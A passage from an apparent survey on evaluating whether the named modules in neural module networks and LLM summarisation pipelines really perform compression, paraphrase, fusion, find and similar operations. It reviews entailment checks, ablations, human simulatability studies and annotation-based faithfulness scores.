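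| Method of merging | True to the article | Covered by the matched sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Joining pieces of similar length | 83% | 94% |
| Joining pieces of unequal length | 69% | 85% |
| Replacing one description of a person or thing with another | 53% | 78% |
| Other | 25% | 27% |

Simple joining was the most common method and the most accurate, so systems that merge the least tend to get better factuality scores. The matching method worked worst on the more complex fusions, and its wrong highlights may have influenced the raters, which makes the 25% figure for "other" especially uncertain. Lebanoff and colleagues report that agreement between raters was relatively low, and even the human-written sentences were rated faithful only 88.4% of the time.

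A year later, the group had people check 2,200 pairs that the same method had matched with a human-written summary sentence. Lebanoff and colleagues report throwing out 621 of these, or 28%, because the summary sentence was not a valid fusion of the pair. Saha and colleagues' fusion module may have been trained on a similar share of bad examples.

People judging whether a sentence is true to its source can favour copying too. Lebanoff and colleagues asked raters whether fused sentences were true to their sources and added no new meaning. The raters passed 67.2% of the human-written fusions and 71.7% of those from the standard generator, which reused far more of the source wording. The human writers had sometimes included facts from outside the two source sentences, but raters also seemed to trust familiar wording more.

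### Entailment checks in GenerationPrograms

*GenerationPrograms* uses entailment to check prompted modules. After a language model plans the answer, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o carries out each step, using a short prompt for the operation. The module receives its input sentences and any instruction from the planner, but not the question or the full documents. For compression, GPT-4o must write a shorter sentence with the original meaning. For paraphrase, it must strictly preserve the meaning. For fusion, it must merge similar information and retain all differences, which is close to the definition of a union.

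The planner's instructions can conflict with these prompts. In one published example, the planner asks the compression module to focus on where the Ohio River starts. The module drops the river's length and endpoint, as instructed, but this removes part of the sentence's original meaning. A tester would have to decide whether to judge the module by its general prompt or by the planner's instruction.

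The main requirement is *local attribution*, which means that the inputs to each step must entail its output. If every step meets this requirement, the source sentences at the bottom of the tree entail the finished sentence at the top, so the system can cite them automatically. The requirement is useful for factuality, but a step that just copies its input always satisfies it.

An appendix reports how often each module met the requirement on two sets of questions, LFQA and ASQA. LFQA has 45 questions with long documents, and ASQA has 948 with short Wikipedia passages.

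| Module | Share of LFQA steps | LFQA outputs entailed | Share of ASQA steps | ASQA outputs entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | 76.8% | 96.3% | 38.3% | 90.4% |
| Compression | 16.4% | 91.7% | 53.0% | 85.0% |
| Paraphrase | 6.8% | 93.1% | 8.7% | 82.8% |

These figures measure only entailment. The appendix doesn't measure whether compressions were shorter, paraphrases used new wording, or fusions drew on all their inputs, so it has no equivalent of the operation table's diagonal or its other cells. The high rates for fusion might come from careful merging, joining sentences end to end, or copying one of them.

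A strict paraphrase keeps the meaning of its source, so the source must entail it. If the entailment judgements are right, at most 82.8% of the paraphrase outputs on ASQA are strict paraphrases. The true figure may be much lower, because the check doesn't detect lost content or unchanged wording.

*GenerationPrograms* also uses the check to repair faulty steps. The entailment model AutoAIS compares each output with its inputs. If an output fails, GPT-4o writes five new versions at a more random setting, and the system keeps the first one that passes. On LFQA, only 4.5% of the steps needed repair, and the repairs added 1.8 seconds to an average of 12.7 seconds per question.

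| Measure | LFQA before | LFQA after | ASQA before | ASQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module outputs entailed | 95.5% | 97.2% | 85.8% | 87.7% |
| Citation quality (F1, out of 100) | 82.8 | 85.5 | 79.4 | 83.4 |

F1 combines how often the citations support a sentence with how many of them are needed or accurate. It rose on both datasets, while answer correctness scores barely changed. On ASQA, AutoAIS both selected the repairs and scored the results, so some of the gain may come from selecting repairs that AutoAIS scores highly. The LFQA result is better evidence because a different model, GPT-4o, scored the citations.

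Most failing steps still failed after five more attempts. The share of failing outputs fell by about 38% on LFQA and only 13% on ASQA. Some instructions may have required content that the input sentences did not contain, or AutoAIS may have kept rejecting acceptable outputs. The repair could also make modules more factual but less likely to perform the operations they are named for, because among five candidates, one that closely copies its source is especially likely to pass. The published results don't show whether this happened.

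A few published outputs, which answer a question about teaching religion in schools, show what the missing tests could find. The compression module clearly compresses, reducing a 24-word sentence to 11 words and keeping ten of them in their original order. The paraphrase module changes the wording of its sentence enough, but on a strict reading it also changes the meaning. The original says religious texts help students "when shared in context", while the paraphrase says they help "by providing context", which turns a condition into a benefit.

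A fusion in the same answer comes close to inventing a link. One source sentence says that students who explore other cultures are more likely to show empathy and think critically. The other says that teachers can help students apply these skills to problems that require brainstorming. The merged sentence says the students are more likely to brainstorm viable solutions, which neither source quite claims. It easily passes the two-word test, and an entailment model might accept it too. These examples are too few to estimate rates, but each shows something the appendix's percentages leave out.

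### Newer models and model judges

Recent evidence on whether language models follow such instructions is indirect. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) asked models to keep their answers to 15 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and cut the answers off at 20. The answers averaged 19.8 tokens, and 99.0% of them exceeded the target. Many would probably have been longer without the cut-off. This suggests that models may not keep to exact length limits, but answering a question briefly differs from compressing a given sentence, and a module can exceed a target and still shorten its input.

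*Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy* (2025) scores whether a model obeys a constraint separately from whether it gets the content right. It varies prompt length, not output length, so it doesn't give a success rate for compression either. But a test of modules also needs separate scores for the operation and for factuality.

A language model could also read the inputs and output and mark which operations took place. Unlike word counts, it could recognise "kitchen blaze" as a contribution from B. The available evidence on such judging comes from related tasks. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini rated sentences that other models wrote to fill gaps in stories. On 300 of these sentences, its ratings had average correlations of 0.60 and 0.56 with those of two human annotators.

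Hossain and colleagues consider this close to the agreement between the annotators, which was 0.65, but the numbers are not directly comparable. The human figure is a Cohen's kappa, based on matching ratings, while the model's figures measure whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. A judge that rates everything one point too high can still correlate perfectly with people. This error would be harmless for ranking modules but not for estimating how often a module fuses.

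A model judge's reliability can also vary with the material. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) tested several models as judges of whether summaries were complete, and GPT-OSS-20B scored −0.10 on one collection of summaries and 0.62 on another. None of these studies tested judges on labeling compression, paraphrase or fusion, so their accuracy on those labels is still unknown. Researchers who use models to judge agents have compared the models' judgments with human labels, and the same approach would work here.

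A modest number of human labels would let a tester correct the judge's errors. Suppose it recognises a share *s* of real fusions and wrongly accepts a share *f* of other outputs. If a module's true fusion rate is *p*, the judge will report

*r* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), so *p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

With *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2, a module that fuses 80% of the time would be measured at 76%, and one that fuses 50% of the time would be measured at 55%. Without the correction, the two modules would look more alike than they are. The correction works only if *s* and *f* stay the same on new outputs, so the human-labelled sample should include outputs from every module under test and from each kind of text the modules will process.

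## What removing modules and asking people to predict them can show

Reading or measuring a module's outputs tests its label directly. Developers also offer indirect evidence. They remove a module and report that the system gets worse, or they show people how the system works and report that people can then predict what it will do. Saha and colleagues did both for Summarization Programs. Their findings show that the modules are useful and the programs are partly predictable, but a system with wrong labels could have produced similar results.

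### Removing modules

Saha and colleagues ran SP-Search, the program that builds trees to match a human summary, on 1,000 samples from CNN/Daily Mail. They tested it with all three modules and with each one removed in turn, and they also tried random programs. They scored the results with ROUGE-2, which measures how many pairs of neighbouring words the output shares with the human summary.

| Setting | ROUGE-2 | Change |
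|---|---|---|
| All three modules | 40.11 | – |
| No paraphrase | 38.28 | −1.83 |
| No compression | 37.44 | −2.67 |
| No fusion | 31.30 | −8.81 |
| Random programs | 15.18 | −24.93 |

Every module adds something, but choosing what to run on which sentences matters far more than having any one module. Neither finding depends on the modules' names. If someone swapped the names "compression" and "fusion" and changed nothing else, the networks would write the same sentences, the search would build the same trees, and the table would contain the same scores with two row headings swapped. "Compression" would then look like the most valuable module, and the scores would not reveal the mistake.

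The large loss without the fusion module is also weaker evidence of merging than it looks. Fusion is the only module that accepts two sentences, so without it every summary sentence has to come from a single article sentence. A module that just joined its two inputs end to end would also remove that limit, and the compression module could then shorten the result. Replacing the fusion module with one that only joins sentences, instead of removing it, would show how many of the 8.81 points depend on real fusion.

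The search may account for part of the smaller losses. It keeps only what brings the text closer to the human summary, so an extra module will rarely lower the score, whatever it writes. Removing a module also leaves the search with fewer attempts. A fairer comparison would give the removed module's attempts to one of the remaining modules.

Removing the compression module lowers the score by less than 7%, which is surprising for a summariser. The other modules probably kept compressing, since they seem to have done most of the compression even when all three were available. But the removal scores don't show how the search made up for the missing module, and the human summaries may have needed little extra cutting once the search had picked the right sentences. Experts could test these explanations by marking the trees that SP-Search builds without the compression module.

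The small loss from removing the compression module isn't evidence against its label either. In the operation table, that module matched its name most often, while fusion, whose removal hurt performance most, matched its name least often. How much a module contributes to performance therefore doesn't show how well its name fits. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that a high ROUGE score does not guarantee faithful modules.

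All three modules stayed fixed in this experiment, so removing one could change only how the search used the others. In networks whose modules train together, leaving one out also changes what the rest learn. Subramanian and colleagues argue that the remaining modules then perform functions nobody intended for them. When a developer compares scores with and without the module, the remaining modules may therefore behave differently in the two networks, even though their names are the same.

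Random programs are a poor control for labels because they can go wrong in several ways at once. A program that starts from the wrong sentences will score badly whatever it does with them. A more informative control would keep the sentences and the shape of each tree, and swap only the compression and paraphrase steps. If the score barely changed, the distinction between those two labels would matter little to the result.

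### Predicting a whole system

A system is *simulatable* when a person can predict what it will do on new inputs. If the names in a program are accurate, someone who understands them should be better at predicting what the program will do. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) describe two tests of simulatability. In forward simulation, people see an input and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and its output, then predict the output for a changed version of that input.

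Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 students, using one network that classified film reviews and another that classified people's incomes. Their design ruled out several ways to succeed without understanding the network. In the forward test, students predicted the network's output on items that differed from the explained examples, so an explanation couldn't give the answer away. They made predictions before seeing any explanations, which provided a baseline. They had to respond to every item, and the networks were wrong on half of them, so students couldn't do well by giving the true answer.

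Most of the explanations made little measurable difference under these conditions. LIME, which lists the features with the most weight in a decision, was the clearest success. It raised accuracy by 11 points on the income data but only 1 point on the film reviews.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) points out that a faithful explanation does not necessarily let people predict the system. For module labels, the opposite is a bigger problem, because people can learn to predict a module that has the wrong name. If a "paraphrase" module shortens the sentence in each of ten training examples, an attentive person will expect it to shorten the eleventh, despite the module's name.

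### The prediction study for Summarization Programs

In Saha and colleagues' study, three of the authors did the predicting. They had 10 training examples and tried to reproduce the system's summaries for 31 test examples by writing their own programs. They did this both before and after seeing the system's programs for the training examples. The ROUGE-2 overlap between their summaries and the system's rose from 62.79 to 66.80. The match improved on 61% of the samples and got worse on 10%.

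If those percentages refer to the 31 test examples, 19 improved, 3 got worse and 9 stayed the same. If improvement and decline were equally likely, a split at least as lopsided as 19 to 3 would occur less than once in 1,000 trials, so luck is unlikely to explain the result. Practice is harder to rule out, because nobody made a second attempt without seeing the programs. Hase and Bansal's students also answered the same items twice, and several kinds of explanation brought almost no gain, so practice may add little. But practice has more room to help with writing a program for a news article, which is a bigger task than choosing between two categories. The authors also knew their own system, so it is unclear how much the programs would help someone unfamiliar with it.

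For labels, the main problem is that the same three modules ran the programs the authors wrote and produced the simulated summaries. Suppose the system ran "paraphrase" on an invented sentence, "According to police, the driver fled on foot", and the module dropped "according to police". A participant might also choose "paraphrase" but expect the attribution to stay. The module would drop it again, the two sentences would match word for word, and the participant would get full credit despite being wrong about the module.

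A wrong label could still lower the score by leading people to choose a different module. For example, someone who expected the attribution to disappear might write "compression" instead. But people can learn from the training examples how the system's programs use each name, whether or not the name suits the module. The study is therefore evidence that people can partly predict the program, meaning which sentences the system picks and which modules it runs on them, but not that they can predict what a module will write. The shared modules may help explain why the score started as high as 62.79, since anyone who guesses the right program reproduces the system's wording exactly.

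### Judging a system by its intermediate outputs

In *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) showed people the outputs of modules in a network they built to answer questions about computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. They trained one version on the correct program and answer for each question, and another on the answers alone. They compared both with MAC, a network that also works in steps but has no named modules.

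Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated how clear each network's reasoning was on a scale from 1 to 4. They saw 200 examples from each network. Each example showed the final answer and, for every step, a heat map and the words of the question that the step focused on. In a second task, the display left out the final answer, and workers judged whether the network had answered correctly. Each network's examples were split into 100 successes and 100 failures, so guessing would be right half the time.

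| Network | Clarity rating | Failure detection, with 95% interval | Network's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules, trained with programs | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 | 96.5% |
| Modules, trained on answers alone | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 | 98.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that their module network is easier to interpret than MAC. The clarity ratings support this, although MAC's display always had 12 steps, more than the module network's average, and a longer display may be harder to follow. The failure detection results support it less strongly. Workers clearly beat chance only with the version trained on answers alone, and that version's 6-point lead over MAC has a margin of error of about 10 points.

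People were worst at detecting the failures of the version they found clearest. Hu and colleagues suspect that training on programs taught this version to produce intuitive programs that don't reflect how it solves the question. This remains a guess, because the 8-point gap between the two versions is again within the margin of error. However, there is other evidence that clarity ratings are a poor guide. Hase and Bansal asked their students to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". For film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with anything from a 2.9-point fall to a 5.2-point rise in correct predictions.

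Hu and colleagues' failure test can penalise a wrong label in a way that the Summarization Programs study can't. If "find" is supposed to locate a gray block and its heat map highlights a sphere, a worker will expect the network to answer wrongly. If the network answers correctly anyway, because its "find" module does something else, the worker has predicted wrongly. But workers can also use clues that have nothing to do with labels, such as a long question or a blurred heat map. Hu and colleagues compared the workers' predictions with random guessing, not with predictions from people who saw only the picture and the question, so it is unclear how much the workers relied on those clues.

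People can even predict a system better from steps it never took. Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022), in *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, asked 50 people to judge whether a model had answered two-step questions correctly. One such question asks for the mother of a businessman who co-founded a certain company, and its sub-questions are who the businessman is and who his mother is. The model had answered half of the 100 questions wrongly.

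| What people saw | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Question and model's answer | 58.2% |
| The same, plus the sub-questions | 56.6% |
| The same, plus the model's answers to the sub-questions | 63.5% |

The sub-questions alone, which resemble a program without its outputs, made no significant difference. The model's answers to them did help, but the model hadn't used those answers to reach its main one, because the experimenters asked it the sub-questions separately. On the full set of 676 questions, the model got 85% of the sub-questions right when its main answer was correct and 64% when it was wrong. The sub-answers were therefore a clue to whether the model could handle the topic, and people could use them without knowing how it had reached its main answer.

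### Predicting one module from its label

A better test would have people predict the output of a module instead of the whole system. Subramanian and colleagues argue that when modules don't perform their intended operations, nobody can reliably use the program to predict the intermediate outputs. An experimenter could test this by giving people a module's name and one input, then asking them to predict the output before they see it. The module would play no part in the prediction, so a wrong expectation would be visible.

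For sentence modules, people could answer fixed questions instead of predicting the exact wording: will the module compress the sentence, will it keep "according to police", will both sources contribute something? One group would see the module's real name, another would see no name, and a third would see the name of a different module. A simple measure of what the label is worth is

value of the label = accuracy with the real name − accuracy with no name.

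The experts found compression in 68% of the paraphrase module's outputs. Someone who sees the name and assumes that a paraphrase keeps everything would predict no compression each time and be right about 32% of the time. Someone who doesn't see the name, but knows that summarisers usually shorten things, would predict compression each time and be right 68% of the time. The label would then lower accuracy by 36 percentage points. For the fusion module, people who trust the name would expect both sources to contribute and be right about 80% of the time. People who see two input sentences and no name might well guess the same, in which case the label is accurate but adds little.

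Participants should not have built the system, and they should make their first predictions without seeing examples of the module's outputs. Otherwise they could learn patterns in its outputs and stop relying on the name. A later round with examples would measure how much they can learn in spite of the label. Each person should see each input only once, under one condition, as in Xie and colleagues' study, so that practice can't explain the result. Inputs should come from the system in normal use, with some extra cases in which the module departs from its label. Researchers should score the extra cases separately, since including them would distort the estimate of how often the label misleads people in practice. Detecting a 15-point difference between two groups would take roughly 175 independent predictions in each, and more if several predictions come from the same person or article.

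Language models could make these predictions more cheaply than people, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both. But Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that models asked to predict a text classifier seemed to rely mainly on their own knowledge of the task. They scored above 70% on several datasets with only a task description and the category names, where always giving the true category would have scored 50%. Adding explanations made little difference to their scores.

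Hiding the category names behind labels such as "Class_1" created a different problem, because an "explanation" that only revealed the hidden names then beat all the real explanation methods. In a test of module labels, a language model might likewise predict a shorter sentence without using the label, and results from the group that sees no name would show this. Poché and colleagues also recommend using several models as predictors, since one of the four they tried did worse with explanations than without.

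The test is simplest for a module such as "find", because people who understand its name should all predict the same result. One careful set of marks on the picture can then be used in place of their predictions.

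## Comparing module outputs with annotated intermediate answers

If researchers annotate the correct output for each step, they can test modules without asking anyone to predict how the modules will behave. Subramanian and colleagues did this for two module networks, one for images and one for text. They ran each network on correct programs, annotated what every module should return, and measured how far the actual outputs were from the annotations.

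The image network decides whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs from a dataset called NLVR2. For the earlier example, "All the dogs are black", the program is

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs]))).

An object detector draws 36 boxes on each photograph before any module runs. The "find" and "filter" modules then give each box a probability of belonging to their output. For 536 examples, experts drew the correct boxes for "find", "filter" and two other modules. These are "relocate", which moves from one object to a related one, such as from a dog to its tongue, and "with-relation", which keeps the objects that have a given relation to others.

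The text network answers questions about passages from DROP, a dataset that includes many summaries of football games. To count touchdowns, it would run the program count(find[touchdown]). The "find" module spreads a total probability of 1 over the words of the passage, and most of it should fall on the phrases that describe touchdowns. Subramanian and colleagues marked the correct phrases, or *spans*, for every module in 215 questions.

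### Scoring boxes in a photograph

The detector's boxes rarely coincide with the experts' boxes, so the score needs a rule for matching them. Subramanian and colleagues divide the area that two boxes share by the area they cover together, a ratio called intersection over union (IoU). Two boxes are aligned if the ratio is above 0.5. A module chooses a box by giving it a probability above 0.5. For each example,

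precision = chosen boxes that align with an annotated box / all chosen boxes,

recall = annotated boxes that align with a chosen box / all annotated boxes,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a photograph shows three dogs and "find[dogs]" selects four boxes. Two surround the first dog, one surrounds the second, and one surrounds a bush. Three of the four boxes align with a dog, so precision is 0.75. The module found two of the three dogs, so recall is 0.67, and F1 is 0.71.

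Precision counts the detector's boxes and recall counts the experts' boxes, because several detector boxes can fit one object. If recall counted the detector's boxes and five of them fit a single dog, the module's recall would be 5 out of 1.

The overlap rule is stricter than it sounds. If two boxes are the same size and one is shifted sideways by a third of its width, their IoU is exactly 0.5 and they don't count as aligned. A shift of that proportion is a large error for a dog that fills half the photograph, but it may be only a few pixels for the dog's tongue. This affects "relocate" most, since its annotated boxes cover 7% of the image on average, compared with 19% for "find" and "filter".

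Sometimes none of the detector's 36 boxes fits an object well, so even a perfect module can't choose the right one. Subramanian and colleagues therefore calculated the best score the boxes allow, which is 0.89 for all modules together and 0.75 for "relocate".

### Scoring words in a passage

The text score starts from the probability that a module places on each correct span. Subramanian and colleagues add up the probabilities of the words in the span, take the logarithm, and sum over all the spans:

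I = −Σ log(probability mass on each gold span).

Lower scores are better. If a passage has two touchdowns and "find[touchdown]" assigns a probability of 0.6 to one and 0.2 to the other, the score with natural logarithms is 0.51 + 1.61 = 2.12.

Even a perfect module scores above 0 when there are two or more spans that share no words. With two such spans, the masses *p* and *q* add up to at most 1, so their product is at most 0.25, which it reaches when both are 0.5. Since I = −log(*pq*), the lowest possible score is −log(0.25) = 1.39. For *N* such spans, the minimum is *N* log *N*, which is 3.30 for three spans and 5.55 for four.

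This makes scores for different modules hard to compare. A "find" module that perfectly locates four touchdowns scores 5.55. A module that should return only the largest number, but gives it a probability of 0.3, scores 1.20 and looks much better. In one of Subramanian and colleagues' text networks, "find" scored 13.7, while the modules that pick the smallest or largest number averaged 2.2. Part of that gap would probably remain even if all the modules worked perfectly. Subtracting *N* log *N* and dividing by *N* would fix this, since a perfect module would then score 0 for any number of spans. The module in the two-touchdown example would score 0.37.

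The logarithm also penalizes near-total misses heavily. A span with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the score, and one with 0.00001 adds 11.5, although a person looking at the highlighted words would see no difference. A high average could therefore come from mediocre outputs throughout or from a few spans that a module missed completely.

Overall scores can't safely be compared between papers either. In *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021) used the same annotations and the same kind of score on a similar network. Their "find" module scored 14.3 before they changed its training, close to the 13.7 above, but their overall score was 46.3, compared with 11.2 in the earlier study. Since 46.3 is higher than every module score listed beside it, the two papers may combine module scores in different ways.

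### Good answers from unfaithful modules

Subramanian and colleagues built several versions of the image network. The one with the most flexible counting module judged 71.2% of the sentences correctly, almost as many as LXMERT (71.7%), the model they based it on, which has no named modules. But its faithfulness F1 was only 0.11, against the ceiling of 0.89. In one published example, its "find" module gives meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but "count" still returns the correct number, three.

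This network's F1 was 0.11, even though its precision and recall both averaged 0.39, because Subramanian and colleagues compute F1 for each example before averaging. A module could choose nearly every box in one example, for a precision of 0.05 and a recall of 1, and almost none in the next, for a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.05. Its precision and recall would both average 0.53, but its F1 would be about 0.10 in each example. The low F1 describes the module better, because neither output would help a reader.

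Pooling the boxes from all the examples gives a similar result. Only 6.9% of the boxes that this network's modules chose aligned with an annotated box, so a person who relied on the program to explain the network's answers would usually be looking at the wrong objects.

The most faithful version, which had a simpler counting module and extra training on individual steps, reached an F1 of 0.47, about half the ceiling, with 68.7% accuracy.

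### How much the scoring rules matter

The figure of 0.47 depends on choices that have nothing to do with the network. Subramanian and colleagues scored the same outputs in three other ways:

| Scoring scheme | Least faithful network | Most faithful network | Ceiling | Most faithful as share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over examples (main result) | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 53% |
| Pool the boxes from all examples | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 49% |
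| Average over single uses of a module | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 60% |
| Average over examples, ignoring near misses | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 70% |

Pooling counts each box equally, so a photograph of twenty bottles gets twenty times the weight of a photograph of one dog. Crowded scenes are probably also harder for the detector, which would explain why the ceiling falls to 0.77.

The third scheme scores every use of a module separately and counts the two photographs in a pair as separate uses. It more than triples the score of the least faithful network. One likely reason is that many objects appear in only one of the two photographs. In the other photograph the correct output is empty, and a module that chooses nothing there may get a perfect score.

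The last scheme leaves out of the precision calculation any box that overlaps an annotated box but falls short of the 0.5 threshold. The main scheme counts these boxes as errors. For the most faithful network, the change raises precision from 0.42 to 0.71 and leaves recall at 0.66, so many of its apparent errors were boxes that overlapped an annotated box. This scheme is very lenient, because almost any overlap keeps a box from counting as an error. If the annotated box surrounds a dog, a box around just its ear, or around the whole lawn it is standing on, would no longer count as wrong.

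The same network ranks first under all four schemes, and the same one ranks last. To test whether chance could explain the gap between them, Subramanian and colleagues randomly swapped the two networks' scores on individual examples 100,000 times. A gap as large as the real one appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 trials, and this was also true for pooling and for single uses. But the order of the versions in between changes with the scheme, and the ratio between the best and worst scores ranges from 1.4 to more than 4. A faithfulness score of 0.47 is therefore hard to interpret without the scoring rule and the ceiling.

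### Inability or a different operation

A low score can mean either that the module performs the operation in its label badly or that it performs a different operation. The second problem matters more to someone reading the program, because the label is then wrong about what the module does, but the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

The results for individual objects suggest that a good part of the low scores comes from modules failing at the labelled task rather than doing a different one. Subramanian and colleagues report an average of 0.71 for "find[dogs]", but 0.29 for barbells, 0.22 for rolls of toilet paper and 0.05 for safety pins. Dogs are common in NLVR2 and the other objects are rare. "Find" is unlikely to do a different task for safety pins than for dogs. More likely, the network has seen too few safety pins to recognise one, and its detector may not draw a box around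 something so small.

Errors in a module's input can also lower its score. "Filter" multiplies the probabilities it receives from "find" by its own, so if "find" gives a black dog a probability near zero, the dog's probability stays near zero even if "filter" recognises black perfectly. A fairer test of "filter" would give it the annotated boxes for all the dogs as input and check which ones it keeps.

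Conversely, a module that does the wrong operation can score quite well. Take the sentence "There are two black dogs" and a photograph with four dogs, two of them black. Suppose "find[dogs]" also filters by color, returning only the two black dogs, and "filter[black]" passes them on. The answer is correct. "Find" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67, and "filter" has an F1 of 1 even though it removed nothing. Together they select four of the six annotated boxes and no wrong ones, for an F1 of 0.80, which is higher than the average for any of the networks that Subramanian and colleagues tested.

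A table of what a module responds to can separate the two causes better than a single score. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Its "red light" detector can learn to fire for either, because both lead to the same correct decision. Suppose a tester has 100 pictures, of which 30 show only a red light, 30 show only a pedestrian and 40 show neither. Here is how that detector would compare with one that recognises red lights but misses half of them:

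| Detector labelled "red light" | Fires on red lights | Fires on pedestrians | Fires on neither | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to red lights and pedestrians | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 40 | 0.67 |
| Misses half the red lights | 15 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 40 | 0.67 |

The F1 scores are identical, but the first detector has the wrong label and the second is just weak. Marconato and colleagues recommend such tables, called confusion matrices, alongside accuracy and F1 wherever annotations exist. Like the operation table for sentence modules, a confusion matrix shows what else a module does. With Subramanian and colleagues' annotations, a tester could do something similar for "find" by checking whether its output better fits the boxes for all dogs or the boxes for black dogs.

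Another way to tell the causes apart is to run the same step inside different programs. If "find[field goal]" can't recognise field goals, it should do badly whatever the question. Gupta and colleagues instead found that "find" selected only the longest field goal when the question asked for the longest, and only the shortest when it asked for the shortest. To do this, the network must have recognised the other field goals too, and compared them all before the module that was supposed to make the comparison.

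The network's answers are consistent with this account. Its answer score was 82.1 out of 100 on questions about minimums and maximums, but only 36.2 on questions about counts, where "find" has to return every field goal. After training that pushed "find" towards the same output for related questions, the count score rose to 58.8, although this training included no annotations of where the field goals were. In this case, the low faithfulness came mainly from the module doing a different operation from the one its label describes.

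### Whether people should write the answer key

Jacovi and Goldberg object to human-made answer keys partly because explanations should cover wrong predictions as well as right ones. If people mark what a model should have used, an accurate explanation of a mistake will get a low score. Suppose "find[dogs]" draws a box around a bush and the network then counts that bush as a dog. The box accurately shows what the network counted, but it is scored as an error because it doesn't match the annotation.

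That penalty would be a serious flaw in a test of whether the output shows what the network used, but it is right for a test of the label, because a reader who sees "find[dogs]" expects the module to find dogs. The key also applies equally to examples the network gets right and those it gets wrong. Subramanian and colleagues present their scores as an example of the graded approach to faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg call for.

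Human choices still affect the result where a module's label doesn't fully determine the correct output. People agree much more easily on where a dog is than on where "grass" or "water" ends. Subramanian and colleagues say that such things are hard to mark with a box and get low scores.

The scores also depend on how the programs are written. Subramanian and colleagues generated the NLVR2 programs automatically from crowd workers' breakdowns of each sentence, and some are needlessly complicated. For a sentence about a brown dog with its tongue out, the program finds a brown dog, finds a brown dog again to locate its tongue, and then uses "with-relation" to check that the first dog is with the tongue. That last step is almost redundant. A failure there lowers the score but is weak evidence about whether the module can relate two objects when a sentence requires it.

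### Reading hidden outputs in CLEVR-Ref+

Annotating by hand is slow and works only when a module's output is something a person can mark. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *CLEVR-Ref+*, avoided both problems by using computer-generated pictures of simple objects. Each picture comes with an expression such as "The green cylinders to the left of the brown sphere", and the network must colour in the objects the expression refers to. Because the computer has the position of every object, it can run the expression's program and produce the correct result of every step.

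The modules in Liu and colleagues' network pass each other a 20 by 20 grid with 128 numbers at each position, which nobody can read directly. The final module, "Segment", turns such a grid into a mask, an image showing which pixels belong to the chosen objects. Since every module's grid has the same format, the researchers could attach the trained "Segment" module to any intermediate step and compare the resulting mask with the correct one.

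The masks were accurate at most steps, which Liu and colleagues call the first "direct and quantitative proof" that neural modules behave as intended. The exception was "Unique", which comes after the modules that pick out a single object, such as the brown sphere. It should pass that object unchanged to "Relate" or "Same", which use it to find others. Instead, average IoU, which ranges from 0 to 1, fell by 0.66 after "Unique" and recovered after the next module. The mask often seemed to cover everything except the object, though not consistently. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network uses "Unique" to prepare the input for the next step. Berlot-Attwell mentions this preprocessing as the one flaw in the network's otherwise good fidelity.

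Inability probably doesn't explain why "Unique" doesn't do what its label says. Each module of this type adds its input to the result of its own calculations, so "Unique" could have done its job perfectly by learning to add nothing, but it learned to change the grid.

Whether the label "Unique" is wrong depends on what "pass the object on" means. The next module can still work out which object the expression refers to, so the output of "Unique" must contain that information in some form. If "Unique" outputs everything except the sphere, the sphere's location can still be recovered from what is missing. But a developer who looked at the mask after "Unique" would think that the network had lost the sphere and might try to fix a step that causes no errors.

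Liu and colleagues trained the "Segment" readout only on grids from the end of a program, so a bad mask at an earlier step could mean that the module chose the wrong objects or that it stored the right ones in a format "Segment" can't read. Training a new readout for "Unique" could show whether its output still identifies the object. But if that readout could pick out the object by itself, its success would show little about "Unique".

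Liu and colleagues also tested the network on 10,000 expressions that refer to nothing in the picture, such as a red sphere when there are no spheres. The network's training had included no such expressions. It marked no pixels in just over a quarter of the cases and at most eight pixels in just over a third. That is a respectable result without training on such cases, but the network still marked something that didn't match the description in most of them, so at least one of the modules that should have narrowed the selection to nothing must have failed to do so.

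The high mask scores in CLEVR-Ref+ and the low scores in NLVR2 don't contradict each other. The CLEVR-Ref+ network learned from simple shapes and had to produce a mask as its answer, while the NLVR2 network learned from varied photographs and only had to answer true or false. The studies also use different measures, so their scores don't show how large the gap between the results is.

### Checking steps without annotations

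Most developers have neither computer-generated pictures nor experts to mark each step. Marconato and colleagues suggest training several networks on the same task until they all answer well, then comparing their intermediate outputs. If networks can reach the right final answers in many wrong ways, separately trained networks will probably settle on different ones and disagree about the steps. Such disagreement shows that at least some of the networks have learned the wrong meaning for a label. Networks that agree may all have learned the same wrong meaning, so agreement is much weaker evidence that the meaning is right.

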